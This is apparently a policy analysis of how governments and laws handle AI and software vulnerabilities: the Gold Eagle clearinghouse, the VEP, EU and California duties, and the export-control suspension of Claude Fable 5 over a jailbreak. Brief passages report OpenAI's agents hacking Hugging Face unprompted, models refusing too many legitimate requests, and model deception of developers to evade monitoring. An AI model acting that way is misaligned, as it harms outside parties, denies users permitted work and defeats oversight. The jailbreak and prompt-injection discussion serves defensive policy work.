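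The time could still be useful for tightening the model's safeguards or warning companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen certain orders more carefully. But the underlying danger would remain even with those measures in place. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, restricted access would have to last for years, or until society has better defences against disease, so it would no longer be a head start in the usual sense.

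### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that gave the federal government a role in this work. It sets the following tasks.

| Deadline | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Give priority to the cyber defence of military, intelligence and civilian government systems | Committee on National Security Systems, Department of War (formerly Defense), CISA |
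| 30 days | Help states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate | CISA |
| 30 days | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA |
| 30 days | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget |
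| 60 days | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management |
| 60 days | Create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system of early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| None | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General |

The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities so that participants do not interfere with each other, finds and confirms vulnerabilities, and helps decide which repairs and patches should come first. Companies take part voluntarily.

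The NSA's director decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on the classified tests and after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still training qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order allows for conditions on confidentiality, security and how the government uses the model.

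A developer might give the government a model on 1 March, hospitals and software makers on 31 March, and the public some weeks later. Software makers would wait a month while officials examined the model. If the public launch date were already fixed, this wait would shorten the defenders' head start. It would be better to let a few important software makers begin at the same time as the government, which the order permits because 30 days is a maximum. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

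The section on AI models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can skip the process and release its model anyway. Developers with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to do so. The government did have other powers, and ten days later it used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5.

Outsiders also cannot judge whether the NSA set the threshold correctly, because the tests are classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models for it. But the government could publish how many models it has assessed and how many developers volunteered. The tests cover only hacking, so a model dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

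### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* says that open-source organisations and critical infrastructure operators also take part, but the government did not name them.

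Gold Eagle works within CISA's existing version of VINCE, CERT/CC's case-management system, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the part that receives reports. Participants then use a shared hub to confirm flaws, rank them and arrange disclosure and repair. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that spots duplicate reports and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

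Identifying duplicates is a good first task for a clearinghouse. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings by November. If all of them were among the 7,349 findings in the public ledger, more than a fifth of those findings were duplicates. A maintainer would much rather read one report of a flaw than separate reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and two government contractors.

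But Glasswing suggests that the scarcest resource is people who can write and test patches, and a clearinghouse does not supply them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. To do more, Gold Eagle would need to fund open-source maintainers or lend them engineers.

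Companies also have reasons not to participate. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found that, as of 29 July, the government had not explained how to join, how it would protect the information companies submit, or how it would set priorities. Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its vulnerabilities. The concern is understandable, because the Treasury also houses one of the main US bank regulators. Barring regulators from using a report against the company that submitted it would help, provided the company still had to fix the flaw.

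The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The Record reports that the act was due to expire in September 2026 and that a senior official called Gold Eagle "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Congress had already let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. A company deciding whether to share a serious flaw needs to know that this protection won't lapse again in the next budget dispute.

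A collection of unpatched flaws is also a tempting target for attackers. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that bank regulators defended their own security to Congress in December, after a breach of a Treasury system. Whether or not that breach was connected to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse should delete full technical details once a patch is out.

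The agencies do not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped repair. Anthropic's figures are imperfect, but because they are public, people like Garrity can debate them.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Governments sometimes have a reason not to fix a flaw, because their intelligence agencies can use it to spy on foreign targets. In the United States, agencies settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" here means the competing interests of different parts of the government. The White House published the current form of the process in a charter in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

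1. An agency that discovers or obtains a flaw nobody has made public submits it to the process's secretariat, which is part of the NSA. The agency recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies, which have five business days to say whether the flaw affects them.
3. The interested agencies try to agree. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement.
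4. If they cannot agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the Treasury and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the military.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reviews it again every year.

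The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and the NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or whether the agency had used any of the others before disclosing them.

EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, shows how keeping a vulnerability secret can lead to harm. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. In May the WannaCry worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

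Faster discovery weakens the case for government agencies keeping flaws secret. The chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is about 26% at RAND's rediscovery rate and about 99% at the rate for Android. If AI raises the rate for more flaws towards Android's, an agency that keeps a flaw secret will usually leave its own citizens exposed to others who know about it.

AI also finds far too many flaws for a board to discuss one at a time. For 2023, the US intelligence community publicly reported 39 disclosures through the process. By comparison, Anthropic reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers in a year. When AI finds flaws in large numbers, the government would do better to disclose them all automatically unless an agency requests an exception.

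### An intelligence agency inside the clearinghouse

The NSA spies on foreign networks and also protects US military and intelligence systems. Under the June order it advises on the clearinghouse, decides which AI models count as covered, and may use those models before most defenders can. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the agency's director among the clearinghouse's members. The agency could learn about a flaw weeks before it is patched and exploit it in the meantime. It could also argue for giving a patch lower priority when its own operations depend on the flaw.

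There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, and its expertise can help defenders a great deal. In January 2020, for example, it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft patched it. But Executive Order 14409 does not mention the VEP and does not forbid agencies to use reported flaws for spying. The VEP charter exempts some flaws found through security research from review if the government plans to disclose them quickly. This avoids a delay but does not stop an intelligence agency from exploiting a flaw before it is patched.

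Companies and foreign researchers may send their findings elsewhere if they even suspect that the NSA will use them in intelligence operations. The simplest safeguard would be to have CISA hold the reports and give the NSA full details only when the NSA needs them to protect a system or help with a repair. The government could also add a written ban on using submitted flaws in intelligence operations and have an inspector general check the access records. The NSA would lose little under the ban, since it could still use flaws it finds independently, subject to the VEP.

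### Whether these rules cover flaws in AI models

No public US rule clearly requires the government to disclose the jailbreaks, prompt injections or other flaws it finds in AI models. The June order refers only to "software vulnerabilities". A bug in the program that runs a model would qualify, but a prompt that gets the model to help with a weapon might not. The VEP charter predates chatbots like ChatGPT. It excludes the misuse of a product's available features to make it behave in unusual ways, which an agency could say describes many jailbreaks.

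An intelligence agency could have good reasons to keep such a flaw secret. For example, a prompt injection that works on a foreign ministry's email assistant might let the agency read the ministry's correspondence. But the same attack could well work on assistants that American hospitals and companies use, because models from different developers often share weaknesses. The VEP was created to handle this problem, but with AI flaws the agencies would have to judge how far the flaw spreads across models and whether the developers can fix it at all.

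Government testers such as CAISI already report flaws to developers under voluntary agreements, so the gap matters most for agencies that have a reason to keep flaws secret. The White House could close the gap by extending the charter to cover any reproducible way around a model's safeguards and any attack that makes an AI agent act against its user. By default, agencies should disclose these flaws to every affected developer, within days for hosted models.

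Gold Eagle could pass those reports on without much new technology. CERT/CC has already coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks that affected several companies, and Gold Eagle works within the same kind of system. It would need a clear instruction to accept reports of flaws in AI models, staff who can reproduce those flaws, and agreements with developers that are not yet taking part.

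## Legal duties and government powers

Most of the arrangements described so far are voluntary. A developer can turn away jailbreak reports, rate its own flaws as minor or stay out of Gold Eagle without breaking any law. The European Union and California have begun to impose legal duties, but most duties with firm deadlines apply only after an attack or an injury. In one case, the US government acted much earlier, using export controls against Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak.

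### When each duty begins

Three laws and a code matter most for governing AI vulnerabilities. The EU AI Act is Europe's main law on AI, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in Europe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of the largest AI models.

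| Stage | Rule | What starts the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | AI Act, models with systemic risk | Offering the model in the EU | Test it by attacking it and reduce the risks |
| Before release | AI Act, high-risk systems | Offering the system in the EU | Make it resist attacks (from December 2027 or August 2028) |
| Before release | SB 53 | Releasing a new frontier model | Publish a report on the model by the release date |
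| Discovery | Cyber Resilience Act | Learning of a vulnerability in a product | Fix it without delay (from December 2027) |
| Exploitation | Cyber Resilience Act | Learning that an attacker has used a vulnerability | Warn the authorities within 24 hours and report more fully within 72 |
| Breach or harm | Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
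| Harm | AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | Report within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Harm, with one exception | SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems such as hiring software, and the later date to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

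Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to carry this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models by attacking them, document the results and reduce the risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside testers and decide whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,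 carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each breach of its own framework, but the law does not set a minimum level of safety. A company that promised in its framework to block serious jailbreaks within a week would have a legal duty to do so, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. The report on each new model must include a way for people to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to answer. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a channel for flaw reports.

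### Most deadlines start too late

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. It applies once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, according to the definition in SpringLex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. The manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other corrective measure, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, even if the manufacturer no longer supports the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a manufacturer does not have to report a flaw that it finds and patches before anyone exploits it.

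It is unclear how much of this covers AI models. A product includes the remote data processing it depends on, so an AI assistant installed on a phone probably counts, but a chatbot available only through a website may not. Jailbreaks also don't fit the definition well, because the attacker is often a customer misusing an account the developer provided. A prompt injection that steals someone's files fits it much better.

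SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: injury or death from stolen model weights, injury or death from loss of control over a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported injured when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if it was the fourth kind.

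If a researcher tells a developer about a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed help with a biological weapon, and no attacker has used it, none of the reporting deadlines in the table starts. Article 55's duty to reduce risks continues after release, and the Code of Practice commits companies to updating the safety report they gave EU officials if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. A serious jailbreak might require an update, but the developer decides whether it does.

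The law therefore applies mostly before release and after exploitation. Little of it covers the period in between, when most outside reports arrive and a repair can still prevent the harm. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will partly fill this gap for software by requiring manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure.

Lawmakers had good reasons not to require developers to report every unexploited flaw to the government. Officials would receive far more reports than they could read, and would have to protect them from theft. But lawmakers could require developers to fix flaws without also requiring them to report each one. For example, a law could give developers a few days to confirm a severe jailbreak and a few more to block it, and require them to publish yearly totals without technical details.

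### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government did not rely on any of these rules when it acted against Fable 5. Much of the newspaper coverage came from unnamed sources, but the main events are well documented.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of pre-release testing by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff. The testers found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

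Amazon's researchers found such a bypass within days. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This part of the story comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

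At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). That included foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

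The letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

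On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new safety classifier described earlier.

### What each side disputes

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the administration's view. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) draws on unnamed sources on both sides.

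| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic get a fair warning? | Officials spent hours asking it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without details of the threat |
| How serious was the bypass? | Any way to unlock such a powerful hacking tool is serious | It exposed simple flaws that other public models could also find |
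| Had the government accepted the release? | Sacks's account does not address this | Officials knew of the release date and did not object |
| Had a Chinese group gained access? | Unnamed sources said officials suspected it | The White House never raised it in talks about the jailbreak |

No published document settles the dispute over the warning, and both accounts may be partly true, since the talks lasted most of the day. The claim about China has the weakest support. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that Semafor, the news site that first reported the claim, could not establish what evidence the government had.

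Anthropic has the better evidence on severity because it published the results of its tests on weaker models. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had given her the report and she publicly opposed the suspension, but the government has not published a technical reply.

Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June the company said the bypass had found a few known, minor vulnerabilities. By 30 June it also acknowledged that an exploit had been demonstrated. The difference probably mattered little, since weaker models could produce the same demonstration, but it shows why a first assessment by the company concerned is not enough.

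Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that the bypass only let the model review code for flaws, which defenders do every day and other models could also do. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos adds that Fable 5 could demonstrate a flaw but, unlike the Mythos models, could not build a complete automated attack.

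Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the controls, accused some of the letter's signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use the Mythos models anyway. That is a fair objection to the letter's broadest claims about defenders, but it does not apply to Fable 5, which anyone could use.

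### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law was an odd tool for this purpose. It lets the government stop a company from sending controlled technology abroad, and giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's weights stayed on company servers, and users only sent the model questions and received its answers.

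Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's drafters thought the department lacked it.

The government's best argument is that access to a model could eventually transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is unconvincing, because giving a foreign national in the United States an ordinary program without its source code does not count as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer the program. It also questions why a rule about military intelligence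 in a few countries should apply to almost every foreigner in the world.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic had nonetheless obeyed it within hours. A company that risks criminal penalties will usually comply before contesting an order, so a legally doubtful power can be as effective as a clear one for the few weeks that matter.

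### Suspension as a way to deal with a jailbreak

The main advantage of suspending a model is speed. Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after receiving the letter and about a day after Jassy raised the problem with officials. If attackers would take a week on average to find a jailbreak and a repair takes two weeks, they have an 86% chance of finding it before the repair is ready. Suspending the model for those two weeks removes that risk.

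Suspending a model is only worth doing if the jailbreak gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. If Anthropic's test results were right, attackers could have found the same flaws with other models throughout the suspension. Defenders meanwhile lost both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, the stronger model, for two weeks even if they had nothing to do with the bypass.

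The order also caused problems outside security. Nolan reports that British and French politicians took it as a warning about depending on American AI. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic senators, warned in August that customers may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict whether a model will stay available. The senators also mentioned the company that OpenAI's models hacked in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the leading American models refused too many of its requests. If any narrow jailbreak can lead to a shutdown, American developers have a reason to make their models refuse even more.

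A less drastic order could have avoided most of this. Anthropic could have blocked almost all cybersecurity requests for a few weeks while it examined the report, as it had done with biology requests at the launch. This would have annoyed programmers, but people using the model for other work would hardly have noticed. The letter did not offer this option, though officials may have proposed something like it in private.

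The order's biggest weakness was that it had no published threshold. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. That rule is based on a model's capability, not the severity of a jailbreak. There is a case for it, because a small gap in a very dangerous model's safeguards may be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic itself had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. With only a day's information, officials might reasonably have preferred to act first and investigate afterwards.

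But an emergency measure needs a way to end. The letter applied "until further notice", with no review date or stated conditions for lifting it. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members asked Lutnick which criteria he would use, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile. A better rule would let officials suspend a model for perhaps three days, then end the suspension unless they showed an independent expert that the jailbreak gives attackers a substantial new ability.

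The EU has a clearer process on paper. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The procedure would probably be slower than Lutnick's letter, but a company would know what the Commission had to establish.

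The US controls also led to a set of rules that bind only Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose them if it failed to do so. Anthropic also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards. The statutes mostly lack such duties on discovery.

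Other companies took note of the Fable 5 dispute. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Someone familiar with the dispute told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". The dispute could also make companies less willing to share what they find. Amazon relayed a jailbreak report that led to the shutdown of a product from a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. A less friendly company might see such a report as a way to get a rival's product withdrawn.

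### The bills before Congress

Anthropic and the senators both want Congress to replace improvised orders with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

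| Proposal | Government's power over a model | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Must approve an advanced model before its release | Schiff also signed the August letter |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Can place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; most measures start after 18 months |
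| Anthropic's draft | Can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part |

Under the MONITOR Act, the argument about Fable 5 would have started before its release. But government testers had examined the model by then, and Amazon's researchers still found the bypass afterwards. Even if the government approves models before release, it therefore also needs the power to act on later discoveries.

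Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because it would require the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. On the public evidence, the Commerce Department could not have shown that Fable 5 posed such a risk, so the model would have stayed online, probably rightly. But the same test could delay action on a jailbreak that actually helped with biological weapons, if officials could not prove that someone was about to use it. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, but its draft would make that power very hard to use.

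The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would fit the Hugging Face hack better than a jailbreak, because OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to. If a person jailbroke a model and used it for a crime, a court would have to decide whether the model's help was an unintended action.

A power to block models does not require developers to repair them. Congress could also require developers to investigate and fix serious reported flaws by deadlines based on an agreed severity scale. Officials would then need to suspend a model only when its developer missed a deadline or the danger was too great to wait for a fix.

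### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Liability law should encourage companies to repair flaws, but it also gives them a reason not to keep records of the flaws reported to them. A company that carelessly lets its product hurt people may have to pay them. To win a negligence case, victims generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen, and a written report of the flaw, received months before an attack, is very good evidence.

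Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfixed jailbreak has a 1% chance of leading to a $500 million lawsuit. The victims have a 60% chance of winning if the company recorded a report of the jailbreak and did nothing, but only 20% if there is no record. The expected cost of not fixing the jailbreak is then $3 million with a record and $1 million without one. A $1.5 million repair would therefore save the company money if it had recorded the report, but not if it had avoided recording it.

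This incentive is weaker for companies that usually fix what they find, because a record of a quick repair helps them show that they took care. It is strongest for flaws that are expensive or impossible to repair. An unanswered report does not prove that a company acted on this incentive, because its safety team may be understaffed.

One response is to limit liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI later withdrew some of its support after public criticism. In the example, removing liability entirely would end the company's reason to avoid records, but also its financial reason to spend $1.5 million on the repair.

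It would be better to protect companies from liability for reporting a flaw, but keep them responsible for the flaw itself. The Cyber Resilience Act does this. Notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*. The company can still be liable if it leaves a known flaw unrepaired.

Courts or lawmakers could also treat an ignored report as if the company had read it. Victims would then have the same 60% chance of winning whether or not the company kept a record, and the repair would again be cheaper than doing nothing. The rule would have to cover only reports that are sent to a company's published address and include a demonstration others can reproduce. A company that receives thousands of invalid AI-written reports should not be liable for overlooking a vague warning among them.

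### Protecting the people who report flaws

That rule would help only if people were willing to send reports. About one in five of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied promised some form of safe harbour, and a company can change its promise. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. This policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers.

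The EU's Code of Practice goes further for outside evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. Signatories also agree not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. This is much better than a non-disclosure agreement with no end date, but it applies only to companies that signed, and Meta refused to in 2025. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by chance also may not count as an evaluator.

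A legal safe harbour could apply to every developer and protect anyone who reported a flaw privately, avoided unnecessary harm and allowed a reasonable time for repair. It would probably bring in more reports from people who lack an institution's legal support. It would need to cover tests for dangerous answers as well as conventional hacking.

Employees often know about flaws that outsiders have not found or reports that their company has ignored. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The company may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that the disclosure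 contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior officers must see the reports every quarter, except any who are accused.

This protection under SB 53 applies even if no harm has happened yet. A safety researcher could warn the attorney general about a biological jailbreak that no one has used, even though the company would have no duty to report it.

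The protection has gaps, though. It covers only employees in certain jobs, so an engineer in another department who sees a report being ignored would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Contractors who test models do not clearly qualify. The protection also does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator or to another developer whose model has the same flaw, although they may be best able to confirm or fix the problem. California could extend the protection to contractors and to confidential reports sent to a recognised coordinator such as CERT/CC.
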